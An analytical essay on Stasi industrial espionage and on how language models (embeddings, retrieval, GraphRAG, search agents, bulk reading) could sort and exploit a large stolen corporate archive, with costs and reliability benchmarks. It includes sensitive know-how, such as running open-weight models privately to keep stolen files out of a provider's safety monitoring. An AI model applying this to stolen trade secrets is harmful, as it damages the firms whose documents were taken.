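If most items had a reader, something else must explain why so few of them made a difference. One possible explanation is secrecy, which limits who may see a stolen document and prevents the engineers who do see it from discussing it freely with colleagues or asking the original designer questions. The Stasi reduced this problem at Carl Zeiss Jena by opening an office in the building, but not every firm had one. Faster reading does little to loosen these restrictions. Software might let a service employ fewer translators and analysts, so that fewer people need to know the secret, but someone must still decide which engineers may have the results.

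Secrecy and politics could also prevent accurate analysis from having any effect, however many analysts there were. In 1981 the Stasi's economics staff wrote a report on how the Politburo's policies were ruining East German industry. Zatlin recounts that Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the Stasi, had the report destroyed and made its authors apologise.

A second possibility is that the documents left out tacit knowledge that their writers took for granted. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that tried to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. No laboratory got one to work from written instructions without also having personal contact with people who had already built one, and some failed even with that contact. One builder had the circuit right on paper but used electrical leads that were too long. The people who made the original laser had kept the leads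 short without realising that it mattered, so they could not have written it down.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing American weapons designers. They found that designers relied heavily on judgement acquired by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. The Soviet bomb project partly illustrates this. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb by 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test their copy until August 1949. Missing know-how explains only part of that delay, because much of the time went into obtaining uranium and producing plutonium, which advice from Los Alamos could not have replaced.

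Better reading could recover some of this knowledge. A final report rarely mentions failed attempts, but an archive may contain lab notebooks, test logs and messages in which people complained about them. A reader who could connect thousands of these records might learn that a batch of blades cracked after someone changed the mould. The same applies to the records of AI research. However, no reader can recover knowledge that was never written down, such as what the laser builders did not realise they knew.

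East Germany's experience with Toshiba suggests that even good teachers are not always enough. Toshiba supplied know-how and customer service as well as designs, but the East German factories lacked practical forms of absorptive capacity, such as clean rooms, reliable suppliers and experience with the previous generation of chips. A company normally develops this capacity through its own research and production. If the Stasi's deliveries displaced research, as the patent figures suggest, they may also have made East German firms less able to use the next delivery.

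The economists found signs of this limit. Espionage helped most in sectors where East Germany was already close to West German productivity. In the working paper, an extra stolen item, relative to the sector's output, narrowed the gap about twelve times as much in the closest quarter of cases as in the furthest quarter. Glitz and Meyersson think that engineers in the more advanced sectors could make better use of the new knowledge.

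A shortage of readers at the receiving firms, rather than at the Stasi, could also explain this result. The first few documents in any industry may be the most useful, and electronics engineers may have had more material than they could study. On the averages in the published appendix, the four sectors closest to West German productivity were utilities, oil refining, mining and food. These four received the fewest stolen items relative to output, although utilities received more in total than any sector except electronics and chemicals. Electronics received about thirty times as many per unit of output as food did. The data cannot separate this explanation from absorptive capacity, because the sectors that were furthest behind also tended to receive the most.

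East Germany's lag in chips puts a rough limit on what faster reading alone could have achieved. In the late 1980s, items that the Stasi did not rate on arrival waited an average of 124 days for a rating. Even on the pessimistic assumption that engineers could do nothing with a document until it was rated, eliminating that wait would have cut the country's lag behind West Germany in 16-bit microprocessors from four and a half years to a little over four.

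### Finding the few that matter

Besides working faster, a better reader could pick out the most valuable items. Glitz and Meyersson found that relatively few high-quality items produced most of the benefit. Evaluators gave the top grade to only 2.8 per cent of the items they rated and the middle grade to two-thirds. In the working paper, a top-graded item had an estimated effect roughly seventy times that of the average item.

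In this estimate, items the Stasi graded as low value appeared to do more good than those in its second-highest category, which suggests that the grades were unreliable, the estimates were noisy, or both. The grades may also partly reflect whether the firm managed to use a document, if evaluators waited months and heard from the firm before deciding. A brilliant paper sent to a factory without a clean room would then have received a mediocre grade.

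Even so, it is plausible that a few documents held most of the value, and that changes what a thief should want from a reader. Over the whole period, the sector received about 8,600 items a year. If 2.8 per cent were very valuable, that is about 240 a year. If those 240 had produced the entire benefit of 10 billion euros a year, each would have been worth around 40 million euros. This estimate is rough, because a good document stays useful for years and the lesser items must have contributed something. But it is similar in scale to the $55 million that Soviet officials thought they had saved with the documents on the F-18's radar.

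When value is spread this unevenly, a quick, imperfect search can be worth more than a careful reading of everything. Of the 15,658 items that arrived in 1988, about 440 would have been very valuable at the same rate. If a first reader picked out 90 per cent of these but also wrongly picked 10 per cent of the rest, the shortlist would contain about 1,900 items. One in five of them would be very valuable, compared with one in 36 in the original pile. Engineers could ignore seven-eighths of the material and miss only 44 of the very valuable items, though whether that loss was acceptable would depend on which items they missed.

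The first reader would need to know a lot about the engineers. A description of a 1-megabit chip might be very useful to a company that already made 256-kb chips and useless to one that imported 64-kb chips from Korea. The reader could not judge this from the document alone. The firms' orders helped, since the Stasi learned from Biermann's application what Carl Zeiss Jena was trying to build, though not whether it could succeed.

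The Stasi had another advantage in its informants, who did much of the selection before anything reached Berlin. According to code names in the database, twenty of its nearly 3,000 technical informants supplied more than a fifth of all the items. In a talk recorded in the Hoover Institution's *Spies* (2024), the economist Milan Quentel presented early results for about 8,000 East German spies, political as well as technical, in which the top 5 per cent had provided 60 to 70 per cent of the high-value information. An evaluator who opened those spies' packages first would have found most of the best material without any new way of reading.

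Many of the technical informants were engineers and scientists. Peter Köhler, for example, worked for Texas Instruments and reported mostly on microelectronics. Such a person could see which drawings colleagues used and which reports they ignored, and could not easily take everything in the building. A hacker who copies a company's whole network doesn't see how its employees use the files. Quentel argued that spies on the inside become more important as a service gathers more data, because they can identify what is worth having. Without such a spy, whoever receives the copied files has to work out which ones matter from the files alone.

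## How does a language model work through a large archive?

A copied company network contains test reports, invoices, old drafts and holiday photographs, usually in no useful order. Lawyers have a similar problem when the other side in a lawsuit hands over a million files, as do journalists with a large leak and scientists reviewing thousands of papers. Most published methods for using language models on large archives come from this kind of work. Some of these methods find a single fact with little computation, while others describe the archive as a whole.

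Suppose an archive has 100,000 documents, about as many as Soviet collectors brought home in a year. If each has 20 pages of 500 words, the archive contains a billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens. Kimi's *Model Pricing* lists a context window of 1,048,576 tokens for the current K3 models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. That window holds about 78 of the documents, so the whole archive would fill it almost 1,300 times.

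Developers charge by the token, and they charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads. The American developer Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for its most capable generally available model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, costs $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written outside peak hours, and double that at peak, according to Franzen (2026) in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download its files and run it privately.

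### Scans, tables and foreign languages

The first step is to turn every page into searchable text. Traditional text recognition identifies the characters on a scanned page and writes them out line by line. This works for correspondence, but a table of test results may come out as a string of numbers with no indication of which column each came from.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) used 2,250 questions that hired people wrote about 800 PDFs from DocumentCloud, a site where journalists publish documents. The running text alone was enough to answer only 42 per cent of the questions. The rest depended on tables, the layout of a form, or visual details such as charts, stamps and ticked boxes. Figures were especially common in the technical documents.

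Newer models can avoid part of this problem by processing an image of the page, an ability DeepSeek (2026) built into V4.1-Flash. Such a model may be able to connect a dimension in a drawing to the part it measures, which plain text recognition cannot do.

Translating the whole archive is affordable but costs several times as much as reading it, because the model has to write as much as it reads. If the translation has as many tokens as the original, it would cost about $64,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $1,000 with DeepSeek's model. Language models can read German and answer in another language, so the analysts could instead leave the documents in German and translate only the pages that an engineer asks for. The Qatar centre limited full translations in the same way. Translating everything first, however, makes it easier to use one glossary, so that each component has the same name in every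 document. Kurt Leidecker's dictionary of aeronautical terms served this purpose for the American translators in 1945.

### Copies and drafts

Employees email files to one another and save them in their own folders, so a company network holds many copies of the same document. A program can find exact copies by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint, from the contents of each file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a different one.

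Document review software often finds near-copies using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct short word sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two drafts share 900 five-word sequences out of 1,000 distinct ones in total, their similarity is 0.9, and a reviewer would probably treat them as versions of one document.

The software can then put the versions in order using dates in the text, version numbers and corrections that carry over from one draft to the next. The file's date is less reliable because copying can reset it. Similarly, lawyers reviewing email can often read only the last message in a conversation, because it quotes all the earlier ones.

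If half of the archive is copies, removing them halves the work in every later step. It also improves searches, because ten copies of one popular report could otherwise take up the first ten results. Putting the versions in order makes it easy to see which measurement was final and when an earlier one changed. But deleting everything except the final version can destroy valuable evidence. An early draft of the turbine blade report might describe three failed castings that the author later cut.

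### Searching by meaning

An engineer who wants to know why some blades cracked may not guess that the relevant page uses the word "fractures" or the German "Rissbildung". Embeddings are meant to solve this. A program splits the documents into passages of perhaps 300 words, which gives 3.3 million passages for this archive. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and does the same for the engineer's question. The program then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

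The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p*, each a list of *n* numbers, it is

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

where |*q*| = √(*q*₁² + *q*₂² + … + *q*ₙ²), the length of the list if one pictures it as an arrow, and |*p*| is the same for the passage. Two arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the question "Why did the blades crack?" has the embedding (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

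| Passage | Embedding | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures near the root of a blade | (4, 3) | 24 ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.96 |
| An invoice for turbine blades | (5, 0) | 15 ÷ (5 × 5) | 0.60 |
| The canteen menu | (4, −3) | 0 ÷ (5 × 5) | 0 |

The passage on fractures ranks first even though it does not contain the word "crack". Unlike the Stasi's keywords, an embedding index can match text that is worded differently or, if the model was trained on several languages, written in another language.

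Embeddings are less reliable for exact details. The alloy codes K417 and K471 may have almost the same embedding, though only one of the alloys is in the engine. Keyword search can tell them apart, but ordinary words make poor keywords. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports that in its collection of 18,619 pages, searching for the single words in a question typically matched about 4,000 pages, nearly all irrelevant. Searching for three-word phrases cut this to about one page but found only 51 per cent of the evidence. Many search systems therefore combine keywords with embeddings.

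### Answering from a few passages

Retrieval-augmented generation starts with such a search and gives the best passages to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Ten passages of 300 words contain about 4,000 tokens, or 0.0003 per cent of the archive. Reading them with Claude Fable 5.2 costs about three cents. Doing this for 3,500 questions, roughly the number of requirements the Soviet commission issued each year, would cost about $110.

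Retrieval suits questions with a short answer in one place, such as the temperature at which a blade failed, but does much worse on themes that run through many files. Suppose 2,000 files each contain one complaint about a supplier's moulds. Ten retrieved passages will cover at most 0.5 per cent of those files, too few to show whether the complaints are isolated incidents or part of a problem that ran for years. The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) draws the same distinction between local questions, which retrieval handles well, and global ones, such as what the main themes of a collection are.

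Questions about what is missing from an archive are also difficult. If an engineer asks whether the company ever tested a certain coating and the search returns nothing relevant, the company may never have tested it, or the search may have missed the record of the test.

Other questions need several documents that a single search is unlikely to return together. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* gives the example of a question about surplus revenue from building permits in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. One report covered 2014 to 2018 and another added 2019, so a correct answer required finding both and adding up the figures. A model given only the first report could not have answered correctly, however well it reasoned.

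### Summaries of summaries

A model can describe the archive as a whole by summarising it in layers. It might first reduce each document from 10,000 words to 200, which leaves 20 million words. It could then sort the summaries into 1,000 groups of 100 and write 500 words on each group. These group summaries come to half a million words, or about 670,000 tokens, which fits into one large context window, so the model can use them to answer questions about the whole archive. Producing both sets of summaries costs about $12,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $220 with DeepSeek's model.

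Summarising in layers works well for finding out what a laboratory was working on, which projects took the most effort and which ones it abandoned. It is a poor way to find a detail, because the first layer leaves out 98 per cent of the words. A sentence about an unusual lubricant will probably be lost there, and later layers cannot recover it.

The model also has to select what is important before anyone has asked a question, as the Stasi's evaluators did when they chose their keywords. Analysts can have the model summarise the documents again for a particular question, but they have to pay for another pass through the archive.

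### Maps of people, parts and projects

A rival might want to know who solved the cracking problem, what else that person worked on and which suppliers were involved. The answer may be spread over a dozen documents that have little in common except a name. A graph records this kind of information as points for people, components or projects, and lines for the relationships between them. Investigative journalists used graphs before language models could build them, for example to trace the owners of offshore companies in the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million files from a law firm.

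*From Local to Global* (2024) introduced GraphRAG, in which a language model builds the graph. The model reads each document and lists the people and things mentioned and the relationships between them, such as "Brandt tested alloy K417". It also keeps the context of each mention, as *ReTAG* (2025) explains. A program then merges the lists from all the documents and gives more weight to relationships that appear more often.

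Leiden community detection then divides the graph into groups of closely related points, called communities, and keeps dividing them until it can go no further. The model summarises the smallest communities first. For a larger community, it uses the original details if they fit into the context window, and otherwise substitutes the summaries of the smaller communities inside it.

When someone asks a question, the model scores the community summaries by how helpful they are. The most helpful summaries go into the context window until it is full, and the model writes its answer from them. This method can handle the 2,000 complaints about moulds, because they would all be connected to the same supplier.

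In the original tests, one language model wrote broad questions about two collections of text and another judged the answers. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) reports that community summaries at all four levels of detail tested did better than plain retrieval and direct summaries of the source texts. This is limited evidence, because a judge that compares two answers may prefer the fuller one without establishing that it is correct.

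A graph can also partly replace the informants whom the Stasi relied on to pick out important papers. If forty other documents refer to a drawing, its owner's engineers probably use it often. The graph cannot show whether the drawing would help the thief, whose factory may be quite different.

The model can also make mistakes when merging entries. Two engineers called Müller can become one person, and an alloy with two internal codes can become two alloys. The short statements also tend to leave out conditions, such as that an alloy passed its test only below a certain temperature. Anyone who relies on the graph for a technical detail therefore has to check the original document. If the model writes 100 tokens of extracted statements for each page, building the graph costs about $19,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 or $320 with DeepSeek's model, before it writes any summaries.

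### Agents that search again

Engineers rarely find what they want in an archive with their first search. They learn the company's name for a part from one report, search for that name, and find a test log that raises a new question. An agent can work in a similar way. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model identifies what information is missing, writes a search query, reads the passages it finds and decides whether to search again. When it has enough information, it writes the answer.

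Suppose the agent is asked why the engine maker changed its casting mould. It searches for "mould change" and finds a report that gives a modification number. It searches for that number and finds a test log from March that records three cracked blades. It then looks through messages from that month and finds one in which an engineer blames uneven cooling. No single search would have returned all three documents, because the engineer's message mentions neither the number nor the mould.

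The agents in recent research need only a few tools. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives its agent three tools, for planning, searching an embedding index and returning a ranked list of the documents it finds. The agent in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) uses keyword search, and its instructions recommend short queries. The agent should look further down the results before rewriting a query, refine a search only when it has found a new clue, and stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

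Agents can also search without an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary commands for finding exact text in files and reading the lines around it. They tested this approach on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that require an agent to combine scattered clues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly with these commands, compared with 69 per cent with an embedding index, and the whole test cost $1,016 instead of $1,440.

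The agents that used simple commands often did better than the agents with an index even when both had found the same relevant documents, because they could search a file for an exact term, read the surrounding lines and check a guess. Finding more documents was therefore not the main reason for their success. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that indexes remain effective for large collections that do not change. A stolen archive fits that description, since it usually stops changing once copied. An agent with both tools could use the index to find a promising document and exact searches to examine it.

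Long searches fill up the context window. Li and colleagues tried several ways to make room, such as cutting each result to 20,000 characters, deleting the contents of older results and replacing the history with a summary. An agent may therefore lose a detail it read earlier and miss its relevance later.

Even a fairly long search is cheap. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps, reads 5,000 new tokens and writes 300 at each step, and rereads everything it has already seen before the next. This costs about $2 with Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text the model has recently processed. Running one such search for each of 3,500 questions would cost about $7,000, or around $120 with DeepSeek's model.

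Agents are well suited to questions that require following a trail, but less so to counting, because an agent that stops when it has enough evidence may stop before finding all 2,000 complaints about the moulds. Some also search inefficiently. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, the best agents answered about as many questions correctly as human searchers, but they made up for poor planning with large numbers of searches and sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops.

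### The cost of reading everything

All of these shortcuts can miss something. Avoiding them means reading the whole archive, which would take one person four million minutes to do once at 250 words a minute. That is about 67,000 hours, or 37 years of work at 1,800 hours a year. The Qatar centre's staff of about 1,000 could have done it in less than two working weeks.

A large state could therefore always have afforded to pay people to read everything once. The Soviet Union would have needed 37 readers, plus translators for some of the material, and its programme had half a billion rubles a year to spend on acquiring that material. But one reading would not have been enough, because nobody can read with 3,500 different questions in mind, and a reader who finishes the blade report on Monday has no reason to remember a figure in it when an engineer asks about that alloy in October.

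Rereading the whole archive for each of the 3,500 questions would take about 130,000 person-years, more than any state could have justified. That is a year's work for 130 times the staff of the Qatar centre, and many of those people would have to be engineers.

People could have used an index instead. If a good one had picked out 100 documents for each question, reading them would have taken about 130 person-years, which a large state could also have managed. The figure of 130,000 person-years is for doing the work without depending on the index. This would matter most when the index was poor, like the Stasi's, or when nobody had thought to file the important document under the right heading.

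Machines change this calculation. The table gives the cost of reading alone.

| | Human readers | Claude Fable 5.2 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (off-peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 37 person-years | $10,700 | $200 |
| A reading for each of 3,500 questions | 130,000 person-years | $37 million | $700,000 |
| The same, reusing stored text | – | $940,000 | $14,000 |

The last row depends on caching. A provider can store the results of processing a text and charge much less when the next request begins with the same text. To benefit, analysts would load the first 78 or so documents, ask all 3,500 questions about them and then move on to the next batch. They would have to ask quickly. Kimi, for example, stores the results for only five minutes by default. Providers also discount work that is not urgent. Anthropic halved the price of such jobs for the previous Fable model. The same discount on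 the new one would reduce the $37 million to about $19 million.

For each of almost 1,300 batches, the model would write a short note on each of 3,500 questions. In most of these roughly 4.5 million notes, it would report that it had found nothing. At 500 tokens each, the notes would add about $90,000 to the cost with Claude Fable 5.2 and $1,400 with DeepSeek's model. A further step would combine the notes on each question into one answer.

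An intelligence service would hesitate to send stolen files to an American company, especially since Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers. DeepSeek's prices would then be only a rough guide to its costs, because the service would have to buy the computers and might not use them at full capacity. Even if this made the work ten times as expensive, 3,500 full readings would cost $7 million without caching.

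### Readers with some specialist knowledge

Unlike the linguists in Qatar, a language model can apply at least some knowledge of metallurgy to every page and take the customer's circumstances into account. An East German chip factory could have described its equipment, its suppliers and the chips it could already make to a model, and asked it whether each document would help. The model would still be limited by what the factory knew about itself and was willing to write down.

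The combination of repeated reading and specialist knowledge is new, and it became cheap very recently. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

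If reading became cheaper at the same rate, 3,500 readings that cost $700,000 today would have cost about $9 million a year ago and $118 million two years ago, for the same quality of work. These figures are only a rough guide to when the method became affordable, because much of the cost of answering an exam question comes from writing out the reasoning, whereas the cost of going through an archive comes mostly from reading, and the costs of writing and reading may not have fallen equally fast.

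*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the fall, from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but less than fivefold a year two years later. Nils Lehr, who commented on their article, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may reflect subsidies instead of better technology. A service that ran its own model would pay the full cost of the computing.

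The cost of human labour has not fallen in the same way. If an engineer spent one working day checking each of the 3,500 answers against the documents, this would take 28,000 hours, or almost 16 person-years. At an assumed $50 an hour, that would cost $1.4 million, twice what DeepSeek would charge for its model to read the archive 3,500 times without caching.

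## How reliable is the analysis?

How long engineers must spend checking a model's answers depends on how often the answers are wrong. The error rate varies from task to task, and published results go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 language models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that 44 per cent of the original effects had largely disappeared by the end of that period, and another 34 per cent had weakened. Models had largely stopped overlooking facts in the middle of long texts and inventing references, two weaknesses that would have mattered a great deal to anyone searching an archive.

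### Finding a fact in a long text

In the classic test, testers hide one unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model about it. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 2.1 found 27 per cent of such sentences, while OpenAI reported that its later GPT-4.1 found all of them in inputs of up to a million tokens. The test is now too easy to tell good models apart.

The basic test of finding a fact in a long text is easy partly because the question usually shares words with the answer. NoLiMa, a harder test, removes the shared words. In one example, the text mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish. Similarly, an engineer might ask which alloys are unsuitable for ships when the relevant report mentions only that the metal pitted after contact with salt.

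Small models still do badly at this. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered 30.6 per cent of NoLiMa questions correctly in texts of 4,000 tokens, but only 4.0 per cent in texts of 32,000. The same model scored 75.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens on a more ordinary question-answering test.

Larger models vary widely. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted NoLiMa to texts of up to a million characters (roughly 260,000 tokens). In one version, the model had to cite two sentences from the text that together gave the answer.

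| Model | Cited the main sentence | Cited the supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 26.1% | 29.4% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the best scores today are probably higher. Open-weight models, which an intelligence service could run privately, lag somewhat. In cybersecurity, for example, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

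Banerjee and colleagues also changed the supporting sentence so that it contradicted common knowledge. GLM-5.2's share of correct answers fell from 79 to 72 per cent, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 28 to 8 per cent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash still answered well but cited the evidence less reliably. This weakness could be serious with stolen research, which is often most valuable where it departs from what everyone else believes. If a hundred published papers report that a coating fails above a certain temperature, a model may misread the one secret report in which the coating survived.

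### Questions that need several documents

When an answer is spread over several documents, search causes more trouble than reading. Banerjee and colleagues tested an embedding search on 609 news articles with 50 questions, each of which needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten closest passages included at least one necessary fact for 82 per cent of questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19 per cent.

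GPT-5 answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly from those ten passages, and 86 per cent when it was given every article it needed, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones. The right articles were always present in the second task, so the gap mostly reflects the effect of failed searches. Unlike the agents described earlier, the models could not search again with better wording.

The second experiment used questions that experts had asked about papers on language processing. Each question identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title, much as an engineer might refer to "Brandt's report". Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1 when it could read all eleven papers in a set, and 0.57 at best when it received only passages from a search. A passage from the middle of a paper does not usually include the author's name, and adding the paper's title and abstract to the passages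 helped four of the five models tested. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 38 answerable questions.

After a poor search, the models declined to answer 24 to 40 per cent of the answerable questions, compared with 13 to 18 per cent when they had the full papers. This makes it even harder to learn what an archive does not contain.

### Model against lawyers

The closest published parallel to triage of a stolen archive comes from a lawsuit. In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave compared two ways of reviewing 45,004 documents from the drug company Mallinckrodt. According to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, a document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A team of 24 people, with older machine-learning software choosing which documents they saw next, took 1,123 hours,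 while one lawyer using a language model took 18 hours.

An expert who had not seen either result then read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. The study measured each method's recall (the share of relevant documents it found) and precision (the share of its selections that were relevant). The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| In the sample of 1,000 | Language model | Human team |
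|---|---|---|
| Documents selected | 224 | 120 |
| Relevant documents found | 64 | 47 |
| Relevant documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, analysed the same data and concluded that the comparison was unfair. In the human process, both the software and a reviewer had to select a document, while nobody filtered the language model's selections. When reviewers made the final decision in both methods, recall was 59.5 per cent with the language model and 64 per cent with the older software. Without reviewers in either, recall was 88 per cent and 97 per cent respectively. They also found that another older method, trained on 2,000 human judgements, did about as well as the language model and ran in eight seconds on an ordinary computer. Cormack and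 Grossman developed that method, but their objection to the original comparison is sound.

The language model's clearest advantage was that it needed less human labour. The older method needed people to label 2,000 documents for this one question, and would have needed new labels for the next. A thief with 3,500 questions would find it much easier to write 3,500 instructions than to label seven million documents.

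The scores also depend on whose judgement counts as correct. The reviewers rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61 per cent of those the reviewers had accepted. The overlap between their two sets was 0.32 on the Jaccard measure, described earlier in the discussion of near-copies. The overlap between the expert and the model was 0.42 if documents the model labelled marginal are not counted as relevant. In older studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35, so the level of disagreement between the expert and the reviewers is normal.

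Precision could be a bigger problem in a stolen archive, where the important documents may be much rarer. In the legal sample, the model wrongly selected 160 of 927 irrelevant documents, or 17 per cent. If it made the same errors in an archive of 100,000 documents, 100 of them relevant, it would select 88 of the relevant documents and more than 17,000 irrelevant ones. But the error rate may be different in another archive. In a 2009 legal exercise, older methods reached a precision of 67 to 88 per cent on topics where about one email in a hundred was relevant. A narrow technical question may also produce fewer false alarms than a broad legal one.

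### When five documents matter most

Recall is an average over all relevant documents, and it can look reassuring even when the result is not. Suppose that five documents together explain how to cast the turbine blade, and that the engineers need all five. If a search has 90 per cent recall and its misses are independent, the chance of finding all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

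The search will find 4.5 of the five on average, but there is a 41 per cent chance that it will miss at least one. The same calculation for other levels of recall shows how hard it is to find all five.

| Recall | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|
| 64% (human team in the legal study) | 11% |
| 88% (language model in the legal study) | 52% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 96% | 82% |
| 99% | 95% |

Misses might not be independent. If all five documents use the same unfamiliar code name, a search will tend to find all of them or none. If it always finds all or none, the chance of finding all five rises to 90 per cent, but the chance of finding none rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

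The engineers may also not need all five documents. If each describes the whole process, one is enough, and a search with 90 per cent recall will almost certainly find at least one. Company archives often record the same fact in a report, a presentation and several emails, so even a mediocre search may find it. Such a search is more likely to miss a fact that appears only in a single message, such as one from an engineer who saw why the castings cracked.

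### Reading the scientific literature

Researchers who review a field face a similar task. They collect thousands of papers, discard the irrelevant ones, extract their results and work out what those results mean together. Models have been tested on each step and do best on the first.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how well people and models screened 1,131 titles and abstracts for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. A full reading later confirmed that 316 of the papers were relevant. One experienced researcher, a team of four assistants and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each found about 82 or 83 per cent of these. The researchers fully read only the papers that at least one of four screeners (two human and two AI) had selected, so they may have missed relevant papers that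 all four rejected.

GPT-5.4 did this well when it received the abstracts in files of about 100. When it received all 1,131 at once, its recall fell to 67 per cent. The cheap method described earlier may have the same problem, because it fills the context window with documents and asks thousands of questions about them. Using smaller batches costs more because the model has to process the instructions more often, but the model may miss less.

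More recent models seem to be better at screening. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, Claude Opus 5.5 screened the abstracts and an engineer independently rechecked a random sample. The model had rejected two of the 53 papers that the engineer would have kept, which implies a recall of about 96 per cent. With so few papers, the true share that the model wrongly rejects could be between about 0.5 and 13 per cent.

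The same model was less reliable at extracting findings from the papers. The engineer agreed with 86 per cent of the details the model recorded, but with only 79 per cent of its entries on whether a technique had made the code better or worse. Those entries matter most to someone copying a rival's process, who needs to know whether a change helped. Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the engineer was mistaken or because a paper's results were mixed.

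Models have the most trouble deciding what a body of evidence means. Epoch AI tests this with tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and drafting short articles, and grades the results by its standards for employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65 per cent. None of the six models tested reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models worked at a contractor's level when analysing a data centre.

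Hong found that the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Both weaknesses would harm the analysis of an archive. An agent looking for the cause of cracked blades might find a message in which an engineer blames uneven cooling, and stop before reaching the later test that ruled cooling out. It might also give a minor change to the mould as much space in its summary as the discovery that made the blade work.

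In a much larger study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings to ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist, though people did so more freely. A reader of test reports needs to consider that possibility, because a change that an engineer credits with an improvement may have had no effect.

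### Tables, drawings and code

Models can do well on tables if the task is clearly defined. *Better Bill GPT* (2025) tested them on checking individual charges on legal invoices. The best models had an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the best group of human reviewers. But each charge on an invoice comes with a written description. Understanding a table of blade measurements may depend on a footnote about the units or a column heading two pages earlier, and a model that misses either can copy every number correctly and still misinterpret the table.

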